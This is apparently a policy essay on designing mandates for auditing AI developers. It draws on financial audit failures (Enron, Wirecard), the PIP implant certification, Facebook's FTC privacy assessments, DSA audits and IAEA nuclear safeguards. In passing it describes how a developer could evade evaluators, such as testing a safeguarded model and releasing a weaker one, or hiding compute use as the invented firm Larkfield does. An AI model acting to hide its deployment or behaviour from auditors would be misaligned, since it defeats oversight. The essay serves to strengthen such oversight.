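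That 2% is less bad than it looks, because the median loss was $104,000, far too little to make a large company's accounts materially wrong, and the frauds that external auditors did find were typically about three times as large. But the same data should worry anyone who plans to audit an AI company mainly by reading its documents. Fraudsters created fake paper documents in 39% of the cases and fake electronic ones in 28%, and they made no attempt at concealment in only 11%.

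Dyck and colleagues studied frauds of the size that legislators worry about. Their sample has 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. For each case they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought it to light. They then set aside the cases that came out through the company's own board or management, and compared everyone else:

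| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | – |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 14.5% | – |
| Media | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators | 13% | – |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% | 6% |

Auditors therefore did worse on the biggest frauds than on the average one, even though they had better access than almost anyone else on the list. Dyck and colleagues found that only auditors and employees got most of their information from inside the company.

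A stronger mandate may have helped. Auditors revealed 6% of these frauds before the American reforms of 2002 and 24% afterwards. A new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for fraud. But Congress also changed who hires and fires auditors and required them to examine internal controls, and auditors faced a greater risk of lawsuits after Enron. Dyck and colleagues couldn't separate these effects, so the increase is encouraging but doesn't show that the standard's wording alone caused it.

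Neither source counts undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated their number by studying what happened after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, when sudden extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed old frauds. It concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If auditors reveal a tenth of that third, they publicly expose very roughly one large fraud in thirty. They also prevent some frauds by refusing to approve a false number before the company publishes it, and a database of scandals can't include those.

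### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about the partnerships and advised on the accounting for some of them. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. According to Dyck and colleagues, the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* first exposed the fraud.

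Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably didn't exist. EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly whether the money was there. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

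A broader mandate would have made little difference in either case. Confirming that a company's cash exists is one of the most basic tasks in auditing, and EY's mandate already covered it. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by asking the developer for a summary of its computing records instead of getting the records from the data centre that holds them.

### A certified factory with the wrong silicone

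The breast implant scandal at the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is a better example of a mandate that was too weak. European law required makers of high-risk medical devices to hire a private certifier, called a notified body. The certifier examined the product's design and audited the "quality system", the written procedures for making and checking the product. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm.

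According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the implant manufacturer PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 French officials established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

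Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU court whether a certifier had to look at such records, inspect the devices or make unannounced visits.

The law allowed TÜV Rheinland to visit without warning, run tests during the visit and demand any relevant information. But the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had no general obligation to use these powers. It did have a "duty to be alert", which meant taking all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court reasoned that a certifier could not do its job if it were free to ignore such evidence.

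Schmitt lost her case because of the distinction between "may" and "must". The German court rejected her claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had evidence of the fraud before it became public. However, the EU court had left the conditions for compensation to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women. Certifiers can therefore face different liability for the same work in different countries.

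The EU has since replaced the law with the 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires a certifier to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of what the factory makes. The requirement is modest, but a manufacturer can no longer be sure of having time to hide the wrong silicone.

PIP got approval for one product and sold another. An AI developer could do the same by giving an evaluator a heavily safeguarded version of a model and releasing one with weaker safeguards, or by changing the model after the tests. An auditor who only read the test report and checked the signature would miss the switch. The auditor would have to compare the model that the evaluators tested with the one that customers are using.

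### Facebook's privacy assessments

Regulators rewrote the mandate for Facebook's privacy assessments after the original one failed. In 2012 the company settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information.

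This looks like an adequacy assessment with a high level of assurance, so it should have been demanding. The accounting firm PwC carried it out, and its reports for the two years to February 2015 and the two years to February 2017 both found the controls effective.

During the first of these periods, a quiz app built by a researcher collected data on up to 87 million people. Most had never used the app, but Facebook let apps collect data on users' friends. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, against Facebook's rules. *The Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015, in the middle of the second period, but PwC still gave Facebook a clean result in its report for that period. The story became a worldwide scandal only in March 2018.

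The 2012 order barely specified how the assessor should reach its conclusions. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments relied heavily on management's assertions. An assessor working this way can easily confirm that a control exists without noticing that it accomplishes little. For example, Facebook required app developers to accept its data rules, and an assessor could verify that every developer had clicked "agree". The FTC later alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access to data, and that its enforcement of the rules depended partly on how much money a developer brought in.

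The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, changed the assessor's job in several ways:

- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts.
- The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and not only certify that it works.
- Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor, and must report incidents in which outsiders improperly obtained the data of 500 or more users to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.
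- The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, and cited several gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in its privacy programme. This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a mandate matters, because the company was the same and the results were very different. But a different firm did the work, and after a $5 billion penalty any assessor would have been embarrassed to miss something again, so the wording may not explain all of the difference.

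### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The annual audit required by the EU's Digital Services Act is probably the closest existing model for a compulsory AI audit. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor has a right to enter premises and see data, and must reach reasonable assurance about whether the platform met each of its obligations. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, and one negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that rejects a recommendation must explain why and say what it will do instead.

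Most of the first reports came out in November 2024. Several contained negative verdicts, and it is an achievement for compliance auditing that firms the platforms had chosen and paid found breaches and reported them publicly. Platforms can now see how an auditor judged a competitor on the same article of the law, and regulators can ask why one platform passed and another failed.

Auditors had more trouble with the act's vague duties. A platform must handle notices about illegal content in a "timely" manner, and must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks to society, such as harm to elections. The act sets no deadline in hours and no test of effectiveness, so auditors often judged platforms against definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied. Accounting firms had warned in 2023, when the European Commission consulted on the audit rules,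 that auditors can't give reasonable assurance without settled criteria.

An auditor's high confidence that a platform met its own definition of "timely" is of little use to a reader who would have chosen a stricter one. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) had also predicted that auditors would become too close to the few rich platforms that pay them.

An AI law that asks auditors to verify "appropriate safeguards" without defining "appropriate" would run into the same difficulty and leave the definition to the developer. The difficulty would probably be worse for AI, because platforms have been handling complaints about illegal content for 20 years and nobody has that much experience with safeguards for frontier models.

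### The case for compliance audits

A list of scandals is an unfair test of audits because it includes every well-known case in which an auditor approved a bad company, but no case in which a company corrected its records in the week before the auditor arrived. Dyck and colleagues similarly note that their data cannot show how many frauds internal controls prevented.

Written criteria make the auditor's job easier. They also let the company know in advance what it has to do and challenge an unfair finding. Results can also be compared across companies. If eight developers all had to get the safety officer's approval before releasing a model and two didn't, a regulator would know to start with those two.

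The work also takes less time and expertise. Ten people can check several hundred approvals, test dates and access lists in a few weeks, and most of them don't need to be experts in biological weapons. This matters because the field has few qualified auditors.

Liability for an audit of procedures is also easier to insure. A court can compare the auditor's working papers with the list of required steps, so an insurer can estimate the risk that the auditor skipped one. A promise to find whatever the company is hiding is much harder to price. The law in the Schmitt case required certifiers to carry liability insurance, and a German appeal court worried that a duty to patients would extend their liability indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for assessors of adequacy is one response to the same problem.

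Audits probably also deter carelessness. In ACFE's data, organisations with external audits of their accounts had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without, and detected the fraud after 12 months instead of 15. The audited organisations are probably better run in other ways, so audits may explain only part of the difference. But a third of the frauds happened mainly because the victim lacked internal controls, and compliance auditors are good at finding missing controls. Another 19% happened because someone overrode an existing control, which is much harder to see in the paperwork.

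Most mistakes at an AI company will be ordinary ones, such as forgetting to rerun a test after an update or leaving a former employee with access to the model weights. A compliance audit can catch both. If the only realistic alternative is no audit, legislators should require a compliance audit and make the auditor state on the first page of the report which questions it did not try to answer.

### Which failures better wording would have prevented

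| Case | What the mandate covered | Main reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | Material fraud in the accounts | Conflict of interest and poor work |
| Wirecard | Material fraud in the accounts | Poor work |
| PIP | Design and quality system, with optional inspections | Narrow mandate, and a certifier that didn't use its powers |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Effectiveness of privacy controls | Mandate that allowed heavy reliance on management |
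| Digital Services Act | Every obligation in the act, some of them vague | Missing criteria, which limit what a clean verdict means |

Andersen and EY had broad enough mandates. A legislator can't fix such failures by adding more questions to the audit, because an auditor who neglects the present questions will neglect the new ones too. Better remedies are inspections of the auditors' own work, penalties that a large firm would notice, and rules on who chooses and pays the auditor. Honest auditors have reason to worry about who chooses and pays them. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

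The PIP and Facebook cases are different. TÜV Rheinland could argue, with some success, that it had done what the law required, and PwC could argue that the FTC had not told it to distrust Facebook's management. A sentence or two in each mandate would have changed the work by requiring TÜV Rheinland to test an implant from the production line and PwC to check some of Facebook's claims against evidence that management hadn't prepared.

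More diligence would have helped in these cases too, since both firms were free to do more than the minimum. But a company that hires an auditor by choice will rarely pay for optional work that might embarrass it. The mandate should therefore require any check that legislators consider essential.

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They recommend that auditors follow a standard process but be free to choose their methods, set their own metrics and widen the scope when problems emerge. This is sensible, but the PIP case suggests that freedom is not enough, since TÜV Rheinland had plenty of it.

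### Procedure until a red flag appears

In 1896 an English judge, Lord Justice Lopes, set out a compromise between checking procedures and searching for wrongdoing. He held that an auditor is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". The auditor could trust the company's apparently honest officers, but had to investigate thoroughly if anything aroused suspicion. The "duty to be alert" from the Schmitt ruling is much the same rule, as is the duty in ISA 240 to investigate a document that appears to be fake.

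An AI mandate could allow the auditor to rely on the developer's procedures and records until it finds or receives evidence that they may be false or incomplete, and then require it to investigate until it can explain that evidence. For example, an auditor who discovered two different versions of the same test report would have to find out why they differ, not just note the inconsistency. The Illinois act may already imply a similar duty, because it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but stating the duty explicitly would be safer than relying on an interpretation of that phrase.

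The compromise keeps most of the advantages of a compliance audit. Honest developers pay for a routine check in most years, and the expensive investigation happens only when there is a reason for it. Liability stays fairly predictable, because a court can ask what evidence the auditor had and what the auditor did next.

But the rule applies only once the auditor has evidence. If Schmitt was right, the evidence in the PIP case was in the invoices, which TÜV Rheinland had to read only if it already had evidence. It didn't read them, so it never got the evidence that would have obliged it to. An auditor that wants to avoid extra work therefore has a reason not to look beyond its checklist, because anything it finds could oblige it to investigate further.

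A mandate can reduce this problem by ensuring that some evidence reaches the auditor even if the auditor doesn't look for it. Employees should be able to contact the auditor directly, because tips expose far more fraud than auditors do. The developer should have to send the auditor its incident reports, as Facebook now must. The mandate can also list events that always count as red flags, such as missing logs, a refusal to let the auditor interview someone, or a safety test that the developer ran twice but reported once. The auditor should have to record every red flag and how it was resolved, so that a regulator can later check whether the auditor ignored any.

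A few compulsory surprise checks would help too. In ACFE's data, organisations that used surprise audits detected fraud after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months for the others, and their losses were half as large. These figures have the same weakness as those for external audits, because careful organisations are more likely to use surprise audits. Still, surprise checks are inexpensive, and they give the auditor a chance of finding the first piece of evidence without anyone's help.

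Larkfield is an invented company where a team secretly runs an internal model for an outside client. The rule would work there if a junior engineer told the auditor that some chips were busy every night with jobs that had no owner. The auditor would then have to get the records for those chips, which would lead to the team. If the engineer kept quiet and no surprise check covered those chips, the auditor would have no red flag to follow, and Larkfield would pass again.

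## How nuclear inspectors look for diversion and undeclared activity

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for diversion every year, including in countries that nobody suspects. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

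Nuclear inspectors have the most developed mandate for detecting diversion, and their methods are public. But for the first two decades of that mandate, they looked almost entirely at material that states had declared, and Iraq built a secret weapons programme during that time.

### Turning "timely detection" into numbers

Countries that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Its objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the risk of early detection is meant to deter states from diverting it.

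INFCIRC/153 does not quantify "timely" or "significant". The IAEA set its own numbers, so it did not have to borrow definitions from the states it inspects, whereas auditors under the Digital Services Act often borrowed theirs from the companies they audited.

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA can't rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

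To decide what counts as timely, the agency estimated how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming that it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the resulting goals for states where the agency has not ruled out hidden activity:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
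| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors also work to a detection probability, the chance that their checks would reveal a diversion if one had happened. The 2001 glossary lists 90% as "high" and 20% as "low", and the current edition adds a middle level of 50%. A sampling formula converts the percentage into a number of containers to check.

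The numbers are open to criticism. A state that took plutonium metal could have bomb parts in ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and arrive three weeks too late. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some physicists have argued for decades that a skilled designer would need much less than 8 kg. But critics can make these arguments only because the agency set specific figures, since nobody can calculate whether an inspector has met a goal of "appropriate" vigilance.

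### Declaring, measuring and sealing

The process starts with the state's own declaration. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state must list all nuclear material the agreement covers. It must also describe the design of each facility, keep records for at least five years, and report changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur.

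Facilities account for nuclear material by "material balance area", a zone where the operator can measure all the material that enters or leaves. From time to time the operator measures all the material inside the zone, and inspectors check the result against the facility's records. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation, and send samples to the agency's laboratories.

Checking records of nuclear material is easy at most power reactors, where the fuel comes in large bundles of sealed rods. Inspectors can count the bundles, and the count should match the records exactly. Plants that handle powders and liquids are much harder to check, because no two measurements of a tank of plutonium solution agree perfectly.

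Inspectors can't be in every plant all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If they measured a container in March and its seal is intact in September, they don't need to measure it again. Some seals electronically log every opening, and others carry unique markings that are hard to copy. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to remeasure what was behind it, though the break doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have damaged the seal by accident.

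Inspectors use some instruments to detect misuse of a declared facility. A state could put undeclared uranium into a research reactor and turn some of it into plutonium without touching any declared fuel. The agency can detect this by measuring the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculating how much power the reactor produced.

The IAEA plans for deception. Its list of ways to hide a diversion includes dummy fuel bundles, false shipping records, and material "borrowed" from another plant until the inspectors leave. To catch borrowing, inspectors can visit several plants at the same time, so that the same plutonium can't be counted in two inventories.

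Under the IAEA's template, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for others. They may make some routine visits without notice. But the state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany those it accepts. Most importantly, routine inspections give access only to the records and agreed "strategic points", so an inspector at a large site may be allowed into one building but not the one next door.

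The template also caps routine inspection. A reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plutonium plant, the annual cap is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the larger of its stock and its annual throughput in kilograms, but the cap is never lower than 450. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days, equivalent to nine inspectors working full-time.

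The 2001 glossary lists "anomalies" that resemble the red flags an auditor might use. They include missing seals, unreported changes to a plant's design, and a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more. Refusing or restricting access is also an anomaly, so a state can't avoid suspicion by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

### When the measurement error is bigger than a bomb

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. A hypothetical plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, 1% of it plutonium, would handle 8,000 kg of plutonium annually, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant.

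The agency's basic test is to calculate "material unaccounted for" (MUF), the difference between what the books predict and what the operator finds:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − ending stock

If the plant started the year with 400 kg, received 8,000 kg, shipped 7,900 kg and ended with 470 kg, then:

MUF = (400 + 8,000 − 7,900) − 470 = 30 kg

The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its material accounts. Applied to the year's throughput, this is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody stole anything, measurement error would produce a gap of at least 30 kg, almost four significant quantities, in one direction or the other about seven years in ten.

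The agency must therefore decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm 1% of the time, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 standard errors, or 186 kg. The chance of catching a thief is then:

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% (false alarm) |
| 8 kg | 1 | 1.3% |
| 186 kg | 23 | 50% |
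| 289 kg | 36 | 90% |

The test barely distinguishes a year in which someone took enough plutonium for a bomb from a year in which nobody took any. The plant's measurements would have to be about 36 times as accurate to detect the loss of 8 kg with 90% probability. A thief wouldn't need to falsify the records, because an accurately recorded shortfall would look like measurement error.

More frequent accounting helps only partly. With a monthly balance, the plant would process 667 kg per period and the standard error would fall to 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. The chance of catching someone who took 8 kg in a single month would still be only 13%. Someone who took 0.7 kg every month would be harder to detect. Adding up the monthly results doesn't solve this, because some errors repeat. A scale that reads slightly low will do so every month, and the error will accumulate along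 with the theft. Operators also have to estimate how much plutonium is inside the pipes and tanks of a running plant.

Real plants have had this problem. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected from its accounts. They later revised the gap to 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities. There was no evidence of theft, but the accounts alone couldn't rule it out.

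At such plants the agency therefore needs more than arithmetic alone. It also needs cameras, seals, its own instruments and inspectors who watch key operations, so that anyone removing plutonium would have to get past them. INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy for the amount unaccounted for. This is good practice because it lets readers tell a precise result from a nearly useless one.

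### Iraq passed its inspections

All of these methods test material inspectors know about. In a 1989 paper for its member states, the IAEA described its inspection goals as "mainly accountancy verification goals", meant to confirm that a facility's records were correct.

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared fuel for its research reactors and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq was also building enrichment plants elsewhere.

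The secret programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, a power the IAEA had never had under an ordinary agreement. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Estimates before the war suggested that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb. David Kay, who led some of the inspections, later told the US Senate that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months away. Other specialists thought it would have needed about a year to build a crude device.

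Iraq had also secretly made a few grams of plutonium using a declared reactor, so the inspectors missed some cheating even at places they visited. But Iraq's declaration, which looked correct, left out the main programme. That programme used undeclared material at undeclared locations, so even perfect measurements of declared fuel would not have revealed it.

### North Korea's figures didn't add up

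North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Samples that inspectors took from the plant's equipment and waste contradicted this account.

Plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium-241, at about 5% a year. Separating plutonium from used fuel also removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. By measuring how much had built up, laboratories could estimate when the plutonium in each sample had been separated. They found signs of several separations over several years. The plutonium and the waste also had different compositions, so North Korea probably had plutonium it hadn't declared.

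Samples could show that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the agency wanted to visit two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. It had learned about them partly from American satellite photographs.

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may request a "special inspection" when the information from a state isn't adequate. The inspection can include places outside the routine list. The agency and the state must consult first, and the extra access requires the state's agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration. But if the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, decides that action is "essential and urgent", the state must act without waiting for the dispute to end.

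The agency requested a special inspection of two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, claiming the sites were military, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. In April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but the inspectors never got full access to the sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

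This was a partial success for the inspectors, because they caught a false declaration within months. Unlike in Iraq, they had samples to analyse and outside intelligence about where to look next. But they lacked the power to resolve the problem they had found.

### The Additional Protocol

The Board had already begun to respond to Iraq. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material. It also approved a rule that states should provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Previously they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

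In 1993 the IAEA launched Programme 93+2, a review of how to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1995 its Board confirmed that ordinary safeguards agreements already covered both. The agency could therefore introduce some new methods immediately, such as wiping surfaces at places it already visited and testing the dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. It concluded that it needed more legal authority for other measures.

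The Board approved a model text for this authority, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, certain nuclear research, factories that make specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Much of this involves no nuclear material, but a state that has to account for its centrifuge factory will find it harder to hide the centrifuges that a secret enrichment plant needs.

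The protocol also creates a right to "complementary access", whose terms depend on the place:

| Where inspectors want to go | Why they may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site, if inspectors are already there | To check for undeclared material or activity | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases |
| Mines and other declared places with nuclear material | To check for undeclared material | 24 hours |
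| Declared factories and research sites without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours |
| Any other location that the agency specifies | To take environmental samples that may resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours |

The two-hour rule closes the gap that Iraq used at Tuwaitha. An inspector who has come to count fuel can ask to see the building next door with two hours' notice, which leaves very little time to dismantle an enrichment laboratory or clean up its dust.

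The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to "any location specified by the Agency", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 have no equivalent, but the access is limited. Inspectors must normally start with environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. If the state can't provide access, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means, such as access to a neighbouring site.

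The state can also ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, safety or information useful to bomb-makers. It might cover a control panel or keep inspectors out of one room. But these arrangements must not stop the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. That test is much better than letting the state decide how much secrecy is reasonable.

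The protocol forbids the agency from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't go through the whole list every year and must choose where to look. This limits the burden on states but makes the agency's analysis of satellite images, trade data and scientific papers more important.

If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activity anywhere in a country, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol in force. A state benefits from the conclusion because the IAEA can then reduce some routine checks at its declared facilities.

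### A duty without enough access

Iraq succeeded partly because the agency interpreted its job too narrowly. Since the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153 had given the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards covered *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. That included material a government had failed to declare, whether by mistake or deliberately.

But that sentence didn't entitle the inspectors to search Tuwaitha's other buildings. Their routine access was limited to the strategic points. To go further they needed a special inspection, which required consulting the government they suspected, and they had little information to justify requesting one. The IAEA had a broad duty without enough access to perform it, unlike TÜV Rheinland, which certified the fraudulent French breast implants and had broad powers but no general duty to use them.

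A mandate must explicitly give inspectors the power to look beyond the declaration. A general duty to verify completeness helps, but the mandate also has to say where inspectors may go, what can justify a visit, how much notice they must give and what they may do on arrival. Otherwise, inspectors will have to negotiate these terms during a crisis with someone who may have something to hide. The discovery of a bomb programme prompted the agency to seek written terms, but getting them took six years, and each state still had to accept them. Whether AI developers have anything that inspectors could track as they track plutonium is a separate question.

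### Consent and special inspections

The Additional Protocol is voluntary for most states. By about 2021 it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria were among the states without it. States with something to hide have the most reason to refuse it, so the agency's powers tend to be weakest in those states.

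Special inspections were supposed to cover such cases, but the agency has hardly used them. Romania invited one in 1992, after its revolution, to examine a tiny amount of plutonium that the old regime had secretly separated. The agency requested one in North Korea in 1993, but the government refused. It didn't request one in Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Inspectors visited the site once, in 2008, and found traces of processed uranium, but Syria rejected repeated requests to return. The Board eventually found Syria in breach without a special inspection.

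Directors general have had reasons to hesitate before requesting a special inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and a refusal can make the agency look powerless or lead the state to leave the treaty, as North Korea did. But every year without a special inspection makes the next request look more extreme. Complementary access avoids much of this problem because inspectors use it routinely in countries that nobody suspects, so asking for it isn't an insult. Intrusive powers are probably more useful if inspectors use them often and in ordinary circumstances.

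Inspectors also depend on tips. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and US satellite photographs helped identify the North Korean waste sites. The IAEA can use information from other governments and public sources, but it says that most of what it uses comes from states' own reports and its own inspections. Relying on those sources is politically safer, but a government that hides a plant will leave it out of its reports.

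### The dispute over treating states differently

For years the agency inspected facilities of the same type in much the same way wherever they were. This was fair, but inspectors went to countries with many reactors, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, more often than to countries that worried them. Since the early 2000s the agency has developed a "state-level" approach, which considers a country as a whole.

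Analysts work out the plausible routes by which a state could get material for a bomb. It might, for example, take used fuel from a reactor, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden one. Inspectors concentrate on the steps that matter most. If the state has no known way to separate plutonium, they might spend less time counting its used fuel and more time looking for signs of a hidden separation plant.

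Russia and several other states objected strongly between about 2012 and 2014. They feared that officials would make subjective or political judgements, rely on intelligence from rival governments, and treat unfriendly countries more harshly. They also suspected the agency of giving itself new powers without asking.

The IAEA's current definitions address these complaints. They list six "objective" factors that may make inspections differ between states, such as a state's nuclear capabilities and the type of agreement it has, and describe the list as exhaustive. The analysis of routes must not include judgments about whether a state intends to build a bomb. The agency also says the approach gives it no additional rights.

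The agency was right to stop spending its time in proportion to the number of reactors. But the objectors' concern about discretion was reasonable, because one of the six factors is "the state's cooperation with the agency", and two officials could easily disagree about how cooperative a government has been. Publishing the factors doesn't remove that judgement, but it gives a state that feels singled out something specific to dispute.

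### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of material they once knew in detail. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2016 until February 2021. After that, the agency could still inspect declared nuclear material, and it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

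Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors. In October 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that they were working in Iran again but had no access to the three bombed plants (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). An agreement signed in Cairo the month before was meant to restore inspections, but Iran and the agency had not yet put it into effect. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

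The situation had worsened by November 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to any other facility. In a report on 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material. The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

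The agency has never inspected one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels where Iran also stores highly enriched uranium. Satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels but can't show what is inside.

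The agency aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but Grossi says it lost continuous knowledge of Iran's stocks about 18 months ago. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran has also accused the agency of helping its attackers, which Grossi rejects. A government that thinks inspection reports help its enemies choose targets has a strong motive to keep inspectors out, whether or not the accusation is fair.

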